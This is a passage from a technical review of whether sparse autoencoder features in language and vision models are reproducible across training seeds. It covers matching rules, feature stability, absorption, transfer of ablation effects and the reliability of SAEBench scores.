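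Song and colleagues trained seven kinds of SAE with 16,384 latents on the residual stream of Pythia 160M. TopK and the closely related BatchTopK were the most consistent, with TopK reaching a PW-MCC of about 0.80. For each kind of SAE, they tried several settings and kept those with the highest PW-MCC across three runs. The 0.80 therefore reflects careful tuning for consistency, and an SAE tuned for some other purpose might score lower.

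Latents that fired more often again matched their partners more closely. The rarest, which fired at most about twice per million tokens, had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 with their partners, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent. More similar pairs also had labels that were closer in meaning. When a language model rated the similarity of paired latents' labels from 1 to 10, pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.7.

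Song and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect agreement. Suppose that two dictionaries reconstruct the same activations exactly, with at most k active latents each, and that within each dictionary no two different sets of k latents produce the same vector. If the examples are varied enough, the two dictionaries must contain the same directions. The theorem uses k × C(M, k)² examples, where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents out of M. For a toy problem with 16 latents and k = 3, that comes to 940,800. Song and colleagues trained on only 50,000, but their TopK SAE recovered the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for a ReLU SAE. For 16,384 latents and the same k, the theorem would need more than 10²⁴ examples. It also assumes exact reconstruction, while real SAEs leave some error. The theorem therefore shows that agreement is possible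 in principle, but not how much to expect on a language model.

Two training runs can differ even when both are largely correct. In another toy experiment, dictionaries with 160 latents for 80 true features matched those features well (0.95) but matched each other less well (0.77).

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, point out the direct conflict over TopK and add that Paulo and Belrose, in the public discussion of their own paper, suggested that dead latents might explain part of it. Dead latents learn little or nothing, so there is no reason to expect them to resemble any latent in another run. If one kind of SAE has many dead latents, it will look much less stable when researchers count every latent than when they count only the active ones. Song and colleagues' data fit this explanation, because their ReLU SAE had more latents that were rarely active than their TopK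 SAE did, and these lowered its score. The explanation remains a conjecture until someone scores both kinds of SAE with and without their dead latents.

### Methods that raise consistency

Several groups have tried to change the training itself. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on large weights to the usual loss:

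L = reconstruction error + λ_w (‖W_enc‖² + ‖W_dec‖²)

Jedryszek and Crook trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia 70M. Across three seeds, their penalty raised the share of features that met Paulo and Belrose's strict rule from under 2% to about 35% of the live latents. But it also left about 90% of the dictionary dead, with 1,699 live latents in the version they examined most closely. Thirty-five per cent of 1,699 is about 600 features, and 2% of 16,384 is about 330, so the number of shared features rose much less than the percentage. They suspect that much of the benefit comes from having a smaller dictionary, but leave a comparison with an ordinary SAE of about 1,500 latents to future work.

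The surviving latents seemed more useful for steering. An AI judge detected the intended change in 13.0% of outputs, compared with 6.3% for the ordinary SAE. These figures exclude latents that the labelling model could not explain, which were 115 of the 300 sampled from the penalised SAE and none of the 300 from the ordinary one.

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) introduces group bias adaptation, a method that controls how often latents fire. It divides the latents into ten groups, with target frequencies from one token in ten to one in a thousand. Every 50 training steps, it lowers the bias of any latent that fires more often than its target and raises the bias of any that hardly fires. Chen and colleagues prove that a simplified version recovers the true features when the data follow a particular statistical model.

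The consistency test used three runs on Qwen2.5 1.5B, with 66,000 latents. A latent counted as consistent if it had a close neighbour in both of the other runs. Group bias adaptation beat TopK, but the old L1 method beat group bias adaptation in three of the four comparisons, though L1 reconstructs activations less accurately at the same sparsity. The test covered only the top 0.3% (about 200) or 0.05% (about 33) of latents, ranked by how strongly or how selectively they fired, so it doesn't show whether the other 99.7% are consistent. The result does add to the evidence on dead latents, since L1 also beat TopK throughout a test that left out rarely active latents.

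*Aligned Training* (2026), also by Brzozowski and Chung, fixes the dot product of each latent's encoder and decoder vectors at one. On Gemma 2 2B, with 65,000 latents, this made TopK dictionaries from different seeds more similar throughout training, as measured by nearest neighbours.

Their other paper shows how a method can appear to solve the problem because of the way researchers test it. An archetypal SAE builds each decoder vector as a weighted average of typical activations, which it finds by clustering the data. Its developers reported much more stable dictionaries, but both runs in their comparison started from the same clusters, so the decoders were identical before training. Brzozowski and Chung repeated the comparison on Pythia 160M with random starting weights. After 50 million tokens, the archetypal SAEs agreed less between runs than ordinary TopK SAEs did. The average distance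 from a latent to its nearest neighbour in the other run (one minus the cosine similarity) was about 0.35 for the archetypal SAEs and 0.17 for the TopK SAEs.

A "new seed" may not change an SAE's starting weights. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) describes retraining SAEs for PaliGemma 2, a model that handles images and text, with a new seed and a new data order. More than 99.5% of latents had their best match at the same index in the other dictionary, and the average cosine similarity was 0.93. Independent starting weights would have scrambled the numbering, so the two runs almost certainly began from the same dictionary. If so, the study tested the effect of data order but not of starting weights. A similar caution applies to comparisons within Gemma Scope, because Google used one seed for all of those SAEs.

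### Why the percentages are not comparable

| Study | Dictionary | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, 32,768 latents | Encoder and decoder matchings agree, both cosines at least 0.7 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3.1 8B, about 131,000 latents | Same | 30% |
| Jedryszek and Crook | Pythia 70M, 16,384 latents | Same, but ignoring sign and dead latents | Under 2%; about 35% with the weight penalty |
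| Venhoff and colleagues | Reasoning model, 15 latents | One matching, cosine above 0.7 | 93.3% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embeddings, 512 to 32,768 latents | Largest one-to-one matching of decoder vectors, cosine at least 0.7 | 91.8% falling to 54.5% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia 160M, 16,384 latents | Average decoder cosine, no cut-off | 0.80 |

The three-latent example shows how much the rule can matter. Its nine cosines give 67% shared features with either matching method, an average of 0.73 with nearest neighbours, and a PW-MCC of 0.68. Peng and colleagues also use a stricter count, which accepts a pair only if neither latent has another candidate above the cut-off. A1 and B1 each have two candidates, so the stricter count is zero. Lowering the cosine between A1 and B2 from 0.80 to 0.69 would halve the share of shared features to 33%, but reduce PW-MCC only to 0.65.

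For the same reason, Song and colleagues' 0.80 does not mean that 80% of features reappeared. They also report how many pairs fell into several ranges of similarity. About 83% of pairs had a cosine above 0.58, so at most 83% can have passed 0.7, and for the average to be 0.80, at least about 48% must have. Paulo and Belrose found a lower share, 42%, on the same model, but the two results conflict much less than a comparison of 0.80 with 42% would suggest. Paulo and Belrose's rule also requires the encoder vectors to match, and their dictionary had twice as many latents and covered a different part of the model.

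A cosine of 0.7 is also easier to reach in some activation spaces than in others. Activations often have a large mean, so vectors that resemble them point in similar directions. When Brzozowski and Chung clustered activations from Pythia 160M, the cluster centres had an average cosine of 0.36 with one another. After they subtracted the mean activation, that average fell to 0.002.

All of these rules compare directions. Suvorikova and colleagues instead compare when latents fire. For a latent with activation f in one dictionary and a latent with activation g in the other, activation similarity is

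E[f g] / √(E[f²] E[g²])

where E is the average over tokens. It is 0 if the two never fire together and 1 if their activations always rise and fall in proportion. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that it can disagree completely with decoder similarity. Imagine that one dictionary writes a direction for "Monday" only in English texts and the other writes the same direction only in French texts, with other latents covering the rest. The decoder vectors are identical but the latents never fire together. The reverse can also happen, with two latents that always fire together and write perpendicular directions.

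Suvorikova and colleagues define a third similarity to test whether two latents have the same effect on the model's output, which the first two measures don't show. It compares how the output changes when each latent's contribution is removed. If the rest of the model were linear, this causal similarity would equal the activation similarity multiplied by the cosine between the decoder vectors' effects on the output. Two latents that never fire together would then score zero, however similar their directions were.

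How similar two runs appear depends on the measure. For the five small SAEs trained on the story-writing model, the average similarity after Hungarian matching was 0.41 for decoder vectors and 0.57 for activations. Some correspondences are also only partial, so a yes-or-no rule for whether a feature is shared loses information. For example, two latents from different runs both responded to "mom", "dad" and "my". A matching that can split latents, and that weights them by how strongly they fire, assigned almost 99% of the first latent to the second, but this covered only 55% of the second.

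Weakly activating latents account for a disproportionate share of the disagreement between runs. In GPT-2 and two other small models, the weakest latents, which together supplied about 10% of the total squared activation, accounted for 28% to 40% of the measured difference. The strongest latents, which supplied half of the total squared activation, accounted for only 16% to 29%. Counting every latent equally will therefore show more disagreement than giving more weight to strong latents.

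Paulo and Belrose published the weights of all their SAEs, and Jedryszek and Crook published theirs, so anyone can score both sets by the same rule and compare the results without retraining anything.

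## Why do training runs disagree?

Training runs can disagree because several dictionaries fit the activations equally well, or because training stops before it reaches the best one. Researchers have found evidence of both.

### Two dictionaries for one plane

Suppose a dictionary has three latents whose decoder vectors lie in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another:

d_1 = (1, 0), d_2 = (−0.5, 0.87), d_3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

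Any vector in the plane lies between two of these, so a sum of those two with non-negative weights can reproduce it exactly. Now rotate all three by 60 degrees:

e_1 = (0.5, 0.87), e_2 = (−1, 0), e_3 = (0.5, −0.87)

The e features can also reproduce any vector in the plane. For example, (1, 0) is d_1 in one dictionary and e_1 + e_3 in the other. But each d has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with its nearest matches, below the 0.7 cut-off, so the measured overlap is zero even though both dictionaries span the same plane.

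If the activations are spread evenly around the plane, the two dictionaries have the same loss, and the starting weights determine which one training finds. If the activations cluster along d_1, d_2 and d_3, the first dictionary needs one active latent where the second needs two, so the first has a lower sparsity penalty.

The same example can also produce false agreement. A rotation of 30 degrees gives every latent a partner with a cosine of 0.87, so all three features would count as shared. A random rotation would pass the cut-off about three times in four.

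A given dictionary avoids this kind of ambiguity if its spark, the smallest number of its decoder vectors that are linearly dependent, is large enough. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains that if the spark is greater than 2m, no vector has two different representations with m active latents. The vectors d_1, d_2 and d_3 sum to zero, so their spark is 3, which is too low for m = 2. Song and colleagues' theorem about agreement between runs relies on the same condition. Computing the spark of a dictionary with thousands of latents is infeasible.

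Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that for some dictionaries, two encoders with the same decoder vectors can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different latents. They propose a looser condition, measurable in a trained SAE, that requires latents to be nearly perpendicular only if they appear in the combinations that real data produce. They also let activations be negative, which would remove the ambiguity in the example, because each e is the negative of one of the d's. Their modified TopK SAEs were more stable than standard ones and had lower reconstruction error.

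Other proofs guarantee that SAEs recover the true features, but only under strong assumptions. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) summarises one result that requires sparsity to be extreme and no two feature directions to have a positive dot product.

Some concepts may have no preferred directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found that a Llama model's activations for colours, temperatures, ages and days of the week lie along smooth curves or surfaces. An SAE can represent such a shape with a few latents that together span the space containing it, or with many latents that each cover one patch of it. Many choices of axes or patches are equally good, so Bhalla and colleagues consider disagreement between seeds a natural result.

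In all these cases the competing dictionaries are equally good. Paulo and Belrose instead attribute the disagreement to the non-convex loss function, which lets training runs settle in many different local optima, some worse than others. They suggest that TopK makes this worse because its output jumps when one latent displaces another from the top K.

### Stable features do most of the work

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* examines the disagreement one feature at a time. The researchers trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active per token. They changed only the starting weights. Taking one SAE as a reference, they estimated the stability of each of its features as

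p_i = (number of other SAEs with a decoder vector whose cosine with d_i is at least 0.7) / 95

The standard error of p_i is at most about 0.05 with 95 comparisons and 0.18 with the eight that Paulo and Belrose's nine SAEs allow. The researchers called a feature stable if p_i was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05. About 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable. The Hungarian algorithm gave nearly the same set of matches.

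To find out which features matter, the researchers deleted latents from the reconstruction and measured how much the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions got worse. They deleted four unstable latents for every stable one because the unstable latents fired less often, on about 0.18% of tokens compared with about 0.44%. Deleting the unstable latents still barely affected the reconstruction and made the predictions only slightly worse, while deleting the stable ones did far more damage. The four-to-one ratio more than makes up for the difference in firing rates, so rarity alone can't explain the result. More of the stable latents fire very strongly, which probably contributes.

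Many unstable features respond to spelling, with labels such as "words starting with 'Div'". Stable features more often respond to phrases or meanings, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Among features with reasonably accurate labels, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of labels for unstable features and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable features and 32% for stable ones. GPT-5 could tell stable from unstable features with 88% accuracy from the labels alone.

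When the researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language, some latents still got high-scoring labels, but the share of stable features fell sharply.

They also compared several kinds of SAE on GPT-2, including these:

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
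| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The ReLU SAE was much more stable than the TopK SAE that explained about the same variance, but it had almost three times as many active latents. For the same variance explained, JumpReLU had a third as many unstable features as TopK, with slightly more active latents. The share of unstable features in TopK SAEs also depended on the base model, ranging from 0.5% at layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B to 47% for a wide dictionary at layer 7 of Pythia 160M.

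### Where the unstable features lie

Unstable latents from different runs point in different directions but seem to occupy the same region of activation space. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents from one SAE's decoder vectors worked almost as well on another SAE. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents also accounted for nearly as much of another run's unstable latents as of its own. The researchers conclude that different runs often produce different axes within a shared subspace, as in the three-latent example.

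However, that subspace is large. Its effective dimension is between 450 and 500 out of 768, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable latents. A random 450-dimensional subspace would capture 59% of the squared length of an average vector, so some of the overlap between runs is expected by chance.

A toy model shows that the mechanism can make SAEs disagree about features that definitely exist. The model had 100 true features in 32 dimensions, with 80 pointing in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched the true features poorly. The data still contained information about the 20, which were partly recovered by subtracting the features that the SAE had identified correctly and clustering what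 was left. This required knowing how many features to look for, so it is not yet a practical method.

*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* questions the shared-subspace explanation. The researchers expected features in crowded parts of a dictionary to be less stable, because crowding leaves more freedom to rotate, but found that they were more stable. One possible reason was that a feature in a crowded region can pass the 0.7 cut-off by lying near an unrelated latent, as in the 30-degree rotation. To check, they compared when matched latents fired on Pythia 70M. The median correlation was 0.90 for the best match and no more than 0.03 for the second-best, so the matches were genuine. This is good evidence that stable features reappear, but weaker evidence about unstable features, which have no match to test and are the ones the shared-subspace explanation is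 meant to cover.

Stable features are also enough to build a good dictionary. The 96-SAE study pooled latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often, and trained the resulting dictionary on about 2 million more tokens. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE, had a slightly higher average label score (0.850 against 0.818), and did slightly worse on two tests of targeted edits. During the extra training, some latents drifted towards less reproducible directions, which suggests those directions help with reconstruction.

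### Splitting, absorption and canonical units

Dictionaries can also divide the same concept more or less finely, which is called feature splitting. In one well-known example, a latent for base64 text (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits) split into three in a larger SAE, for letters, digits, and encoded ASCII.

Absorption happens when a specific latent also represents a general feature on some inputs, so the general latent doesn't fire on them. Suppose the word "lion" produces the activation g + t, where g is a direction for words starting with L and t is a direction for lions. An SAE could represent this with two latents, one for each direction. It could also give its lion latent the combined direction g + t and leave the L latent silent on "lion". The second solution uses only one active latent, so the sparsity penalty favours it. The L latent would then be labelled "words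 starting with L" even though it doesn't fire on "lion".

Absorption could make runs disagree if it affected different words in each run. If g and t are perpendicular and equally long, the lion latents from a run with absorption and a run without it have a cosine similarity of 1/√2, or about 0.71. This is just above the cut-off, and a slightly longer g would bring it below.

In the Gemma Scope SAEs, *A is for Absorption* (2024) found more absorption in wider and sparser dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose argue from this kind of pattern that absorption is not the main reason seeds disagree. Their argument compares what absorption would predict with what happened when they changed the settings of their SAEs:

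| Change | Effect on absorption | Predicted effect on overlap | Observed effect on overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| More latents | More | Falls | Falls |
| More active latents per token | Less | Rises | Falls |
| Longer training | More | Falls | Rises |

Two of the three predictions fail. The paper also reports no absorption in its own SAEs, but cautions that these were trained on MLP outputs, while the available test was designed mainly for the residual stream.

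*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent support from the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. ReLU SAEs trained on 500 million tokens had absorption scores about 0.10 higher than those trained on 5 million, yet more data brought their features closer to those of the longest run. For BatchTopK SAEs, the change in absorption was too small to distinguish from chance.

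This evidence makes absorption unlikely to be the main cause, but it doesn't rule out a smaller role, because changing a setting affects more than absorption. For example, more active latents per token means more ways to combine latents into the same vector, and the resulting disagreement could outweigh any benefit from reduced absorption.

Splitting suggests that there may be no correct size for a dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, define canonical units as unique, complete and atomic (indivisible). They tested completeness by adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If a latent improved the reconstruction, it added information that the smaller SAE lacked. One such latent, for the phrase "make sure", appeared in a GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 latents but had no close counterpart in one with 768.

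A meta-SAE is a second SAE trained on the decoder vectors of the first, to test whether the first SAE's latents are atomic or can be split into smaller parts. A meta-SAE trained on a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents split the latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany, and words starting with a capital E. When GPT-4o-mini saw only the labels of a latent's parts, it picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

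Sparsity explains why a large SAE might learn such combinations. With three colours and three shapes, a small SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and activate two for a blue square. A larger SAE can use nine latents, one for each combination, and activate only one. The nine-latent version is sparser even if the model represents colour and shape separately.

The meta-SAE explained only about 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, so the rest may include information specific to Einstein that does not break down into these parts. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. But their GPT-2 SAEs failed the tests for completeness and atomicity even though they used ReLU and an L1 penalty, the kind that agrees most between seeds. Agreement between runs is therefore not enough to show that a dictionary contains the model's basic units.

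### Reconstruction converges before features do

More training removes some disagreement, and can keep doing so long after reconstruction, the usual measure of progress, stops improving. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, but the average cosine similarity between each latent and its nearest neighbour in another run kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. It levelled off at 0.73, or 2.44 times the value for random dictionaries. Liu found the same delay in three Pythia models.

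Liu also found that a high similarity score early in training can be misleading. Restarting dead latents raised similarity to 0.888 at epoch 10, but it then fell below that of SAEs trained without restarts.

Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on different amounts of data and compared each with one trained on 500 million tokens. The table shows their results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. The middle column gives the average shortfall in how well reconstructions preserve the model's predictions, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

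| Training tokens | Shortfall from the 500-million-token run | Features shared with that run |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.007 | 2% |
| 25 million | 0.002 | 17% |
| 50 million | 0.002 | 29% |

From 25 to 50 million tokens, the shortfall stayed the same to three decimal places while the share of matching features rose by 12 percentage points. A good reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary's individual features would reappear in another training run.

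These percentages do not measure agreement between seeds. In two of Ghosh and colleagues' three example pairs, the matched latent has the same number in both dictionaries, so the runs probably started from the same weights, as the PaliGemma 2 SAEs seem to have. The overlap might well be lower with independent seeds.

More training doesn't remove all the disagreement. In the GPT-2 experiments in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, the unstable share fell early on but levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. In the Pythia 70M experiments, where almost no features were stable at k = 256, 69% of the latents were dead after a billion tokens, and only about 16% of the live ones were stable. More data alone may not be enough. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on growing amounts of data will converge on the same features, but only if training finds the best solution and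 that solution is unique.

### Definite features, or one useful description among several?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAE features are a practical way of dividing up activation space rather than a complete list of the features the model uses. The alternative is that the model has definite features and training finds them imperfectly.

Much of the evidence fits both the view that models have definite features and the view that a dictionary is one of several useful descriptions. Most of the features in a good dictionary reappear often, and this reproducibility drops sharply when the language model has random weights, so dictionaries must reflect something the model has learned. But each of several useful descriptions would also reflect what the model has learned. The growth in agreement during training fits definite features better, while the 8% plateau and the smooth shapes that Bhalla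 and colleagues found fit multiple descriptions better. The plateau is weak evidence, though, because in the toy model SAEs disagreed even about features that were built in. The answer could also vary by concept. A model might have a definite direction for a particular phrase but none for a particular shade of blue.

Comparing the losses of dictionaries that disagree is one way to distinguish the two views. If the dictionaries are equally good descriptions, they should reach the same loss after long training. If training is missing definite features, a dictionary that comes closer to those features should reach a lower loss. The closest existing test is the dictionary built from stable features, which roughly matched an ordinary SAE but did not beat it. This slightly favours the view that several descriptions are equally good, although the dictionary's extra training was brief.

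Better agreement between runs would not prove that a method had found true features. Nelson and colleagues point out that a method must give consistent results to recover true features, but a method can also be consistent because it makes the same arbitrary choice every time, as the archetypal SAEs that started from identical clusters did. Agreement between methods with different built-in biases would be more convincing.

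The most direct test is to change the model's activations and see which directions affect its output. In the three-latent plane, researchers could push the activations towards each angle in turn. Sharp changes in the output at three angles would suggest definite features, while smooth changes across all angles would suggest that the choice of axes is arbitrary. Bhalla and colleagues ran a similar test by gradually moving a Llama model's activations between typical values of a concept, such as from "Wednesday" to "Thursday". The model's output changed smoothly, which suggests that at least some concepts have no single correct set of directions. Repeating the test in the region occupied by GPT-2's unstable latents would show whether the same is true there.

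## Do measured effects and scores survive a change of dictionary?

Scores averaged over a whole dictionary barely change from one training run to the next, but the effect of removing a single latent usually carries over only if the new dictionary has a close counterpart to that latent. Similar scores are weak evidence that two dictionaries describe a model the same way, because dictionaries with random parts can also get similar scores.

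### Matching features and matching conclusions

Suppose a study explains some behaviour with five latents, and each has a 42% chance of reappearing in a second dictionary, the rate Paulo and Belrose found on Pythia. If the five chances were independent, the probability that all five would reappear is 0.42⁵, or about 1.3%.

It is unrealistic to assume that the latents in one explanation reappear independently, because they tend to be alike. Researchers often pick latents that fire frequently or strongly, and these are more likely than average to reappear in another dictionary. If each of the five had a 95% chance of reappearing, all five would reappear 77% of the time. Five latents for rare spellings might each have a 5% chance, and all five would almost never reappear together.

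A conclusion can also hold in a second dictionary that has no matching latents. In the three-latent plane described earlier, no d latent has a match among the e latents, but both sets cover the whole plane. Removing every latent in the plane would therefore delete the same part of the activation with either dictionary and have the same effect on the model.

A claim about d_1 alone is less likely to hold in another dictionary. The activation (0.5, 0.87) is d_1 + d_2 in the first dictionary and e_1 in the second. Removing d_1 leaves d_2, which is (−0.5, 0.87). In the second dictionary only e_1 is active, and shrinking it never produces d_2. Two dictionaries can therefore give the same result for a group of latents but different results for its individual members.

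### Carrying an ablation from one dictionary to another

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested single latents directly in DINOv2 and SigLIP, two vision models that turn an image into one vector per patch. For each combination of model, layer and dictionary size, Li trained five SAEs from different seeds and sampled 128 latents from each. The Hungarian algorithm then matched each latent to one in each of the other four SAEs, which gave 2,560 pairs per combination.

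Let δ be the change in the model's output after ablating the first latent, and δ′ the change after ablating its match instead. Li's output error is

ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

summed over every output vector for 500 images that played no part in training. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25, which means that the two effects differ by no more than half the size of the first. For example, a match that has the right effect at half strength just passes.

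Li called a match strong if the decoder and encoder cosine similarities both exceeded 0.7, which is close to Paulo and Belrose's rule for shared features.

| Model and layer | Latents | Strong matches (of 2,560 pairs) | Strong matches that pass | Share of all pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 512 | 304 (59%) | 12% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,301 | 1,035 (80%) | 41% |
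| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 2,016 | 1,790 (89%) | 70% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,338 | 1,057 (79%) | 41% |

The second row comes from the SAEs that Li used to design the test, so it is not independent evidence. Its figures for strong matches come from subtracting the figures for weak matches.

A strong match is close to necessary for passing, but not sufficient. Only 3 of the 5,073 weak matches in the table's four settings passed, while 208 of the 512 strong matches at layer 6 failed.

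Between layers 6 and 11 of DINOv2, with the same number of latents, the share of all pairs that passed rose from 12% to 41%. Most of the rise came from strong matches, which increased from 20% of pairs to 51%. The layer itself may not be the cause, because the layer 6 SAEs were very dense, with 552 latents active at a time, and this may have lowered their match rate. An edit at layer 6 also passes through six layers before it reaches the output, compared with one for an edit at layer 11.

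Some simple algebra shows why a cosine of 0.7 guarantees so little. At the layer where the ablation takes place, before any later layer has run, the same error equals

1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the two decoder vectors, ρ is the activation similarity defined earlier, and r is the overall size of the second latent's activations divided by that of the first. The best possible r gives an error of 1 − c²ρ², so reaching 0.25 requires cρ to be at least 0.87. Two latents with a decoder cosine of 0.7 cannot reach that error even if they always fire together. Li searched for the cut-offs that best predicted the output test and found 0.96 for the decoder cosine.

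This layer error is a good substitute for the full test. In the three settings not used for design, it gave the wrong prediction for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs. At layer 6 it added about a hundredth of a second per pair, compared with about one second for running the later layers. Li thought of it after seeing the main results, but it did almost as well on new images and on a new sample of latents. One pair repeatedly passed at the layer (an error of 0.18) but failed at the output (0.45), so researchers who care about a particular edit still need the full test.

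Li also tested whether several latents could stand in for one that had no good match. Even when the substitute was a weighted sum of all the latents in the second SAE, fitted to imitate the first latent, it passed in at most 11 of the weak-match cases in each setting. The three-latent plane shows how this can happen when two dictionaries cover the same region. The effects of removing whole groups of latents from each SAE might agree better, but the experiment did not compare them.

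At layer 6, 50 of the 640 sampled latents passed with their matches in all four other SAEs. If each pair independently had a 12% chance of passing, the expected number would be about 0.1.

As a control, Li paired trained latents with latents from SAEs whose decoder vectors stayed at their random starting values. None of the 3,200 pairs in any setting passed. This suggests that not every sparse dictionary would produce the results seen with trained SAEs. Those results come from images and may not hold for language models.

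### What the benchmark scores measure

Most comparisons between dictionaries use scores instead of single effects, and the scores usually come from SAEBench, a public collection of tests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of these tests. He first ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the test's random seed, so any variation in the scores is measurement noise.

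| Test | What it measures | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | How well a simple classifier can detect a concept, such as a profession, from one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| sae-probes | The same, with 113 datasets instead of 5 | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Label score | Whether a latent's label predicts when it fires | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
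| RAVEL | Whether an edit can change one fact about something and leave other facts alone | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR), 10 latents | Whether ablating latents for one concept, such as gender, removes its influence on a classifier for another, such as profession | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP), 50 latents | Whether ablating latents for one class harms only the classifier for that class | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

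The last column gives how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is unlikely to be noise. For TPP, that gap is almost as large as the score.

A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. To check for this, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on synthetic activations built from known features and compared each SAE's scores with how closely its decoder vectors matched the true directions. The comparison used rank correlation, which is 1 if a test ranks the SAEs in the right order and 0 if its ranking is unrelated to the right one. For concepts the SAEs had room to learn at least in part, sparse probing had correlations of 0.48 to 0.87. TPP at its usual setting of 10 latents had a correlation of −0.03. SCR had a correlation of 0.65 with 10 latents but −0.64 with 500, where better SAEs tended to get lower scores. Even with 10, SCR ranked a perfect dictionary, made from the true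 features, below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Chanin could not check label scores or RAVEL this way, because they need real text and a real language model.

Chanin also tested whether the scores can separate good dictionaries from slightly worse ones, using four variants of one SAE design with three training seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants: four measures of reconstruction, sae-probes with one or five latents, and the overall RAVEL score. Ordinary one-latent sparse probing ranked a different variant first for each seed, so a group that trained each variant once would have picked a winner largely by chance. SCR and TPP scores with 500 latents fell as training went on, and Chanin recommends against using either metric.

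These results used different seeds for the tests and for the training, and only different training seeds show how much a score depends on the dictionary. In *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) provide a larger sample of results across training seeds. As baselines for a new method, they trained two common types of SAE on Gemma 2 2B from five seeds at each setting. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.001 to 0.004 for one-latent accuracy on the 113 probing datasets, and 0.002 to 0.009 for RAVEL.

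Those differences are small, even though the dictionaries probably have many unmatched latents. But the probing score hardly changes in response to other changes either. Going from 16,000 to 524,000 latents raised it by only about 0.006. The score could therefore stay the same even if most of the individual latents changed.

Other experiments had similar results. Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on 5 million tokens did about as well at one-latent probing as SAEs trained on 500 million, and sometimes better, despite the low share of matching features described earlier. More data did not reliably improve label scores. Jedryszek and Crook tested a weight penalty that raised both the share of reproducible features and the success rate of steering, but left the distribution of label scores about the same.

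### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how well a dictionary can score if it is not allowed to learn properly. They trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B alongside three restricted versions:

- In the frozen-decoder version, the decoder vectors keep their random starting values and only the rest of the SAE learns.
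- In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder vectors keep their random starting values, while the thresholds and decoder learn.
- In the soft-frozen version, each decoder vector can move but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

The results below are for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12, averaged over three seeds.

| Version | Variance explained | One-latent probing | RAVEL |
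|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

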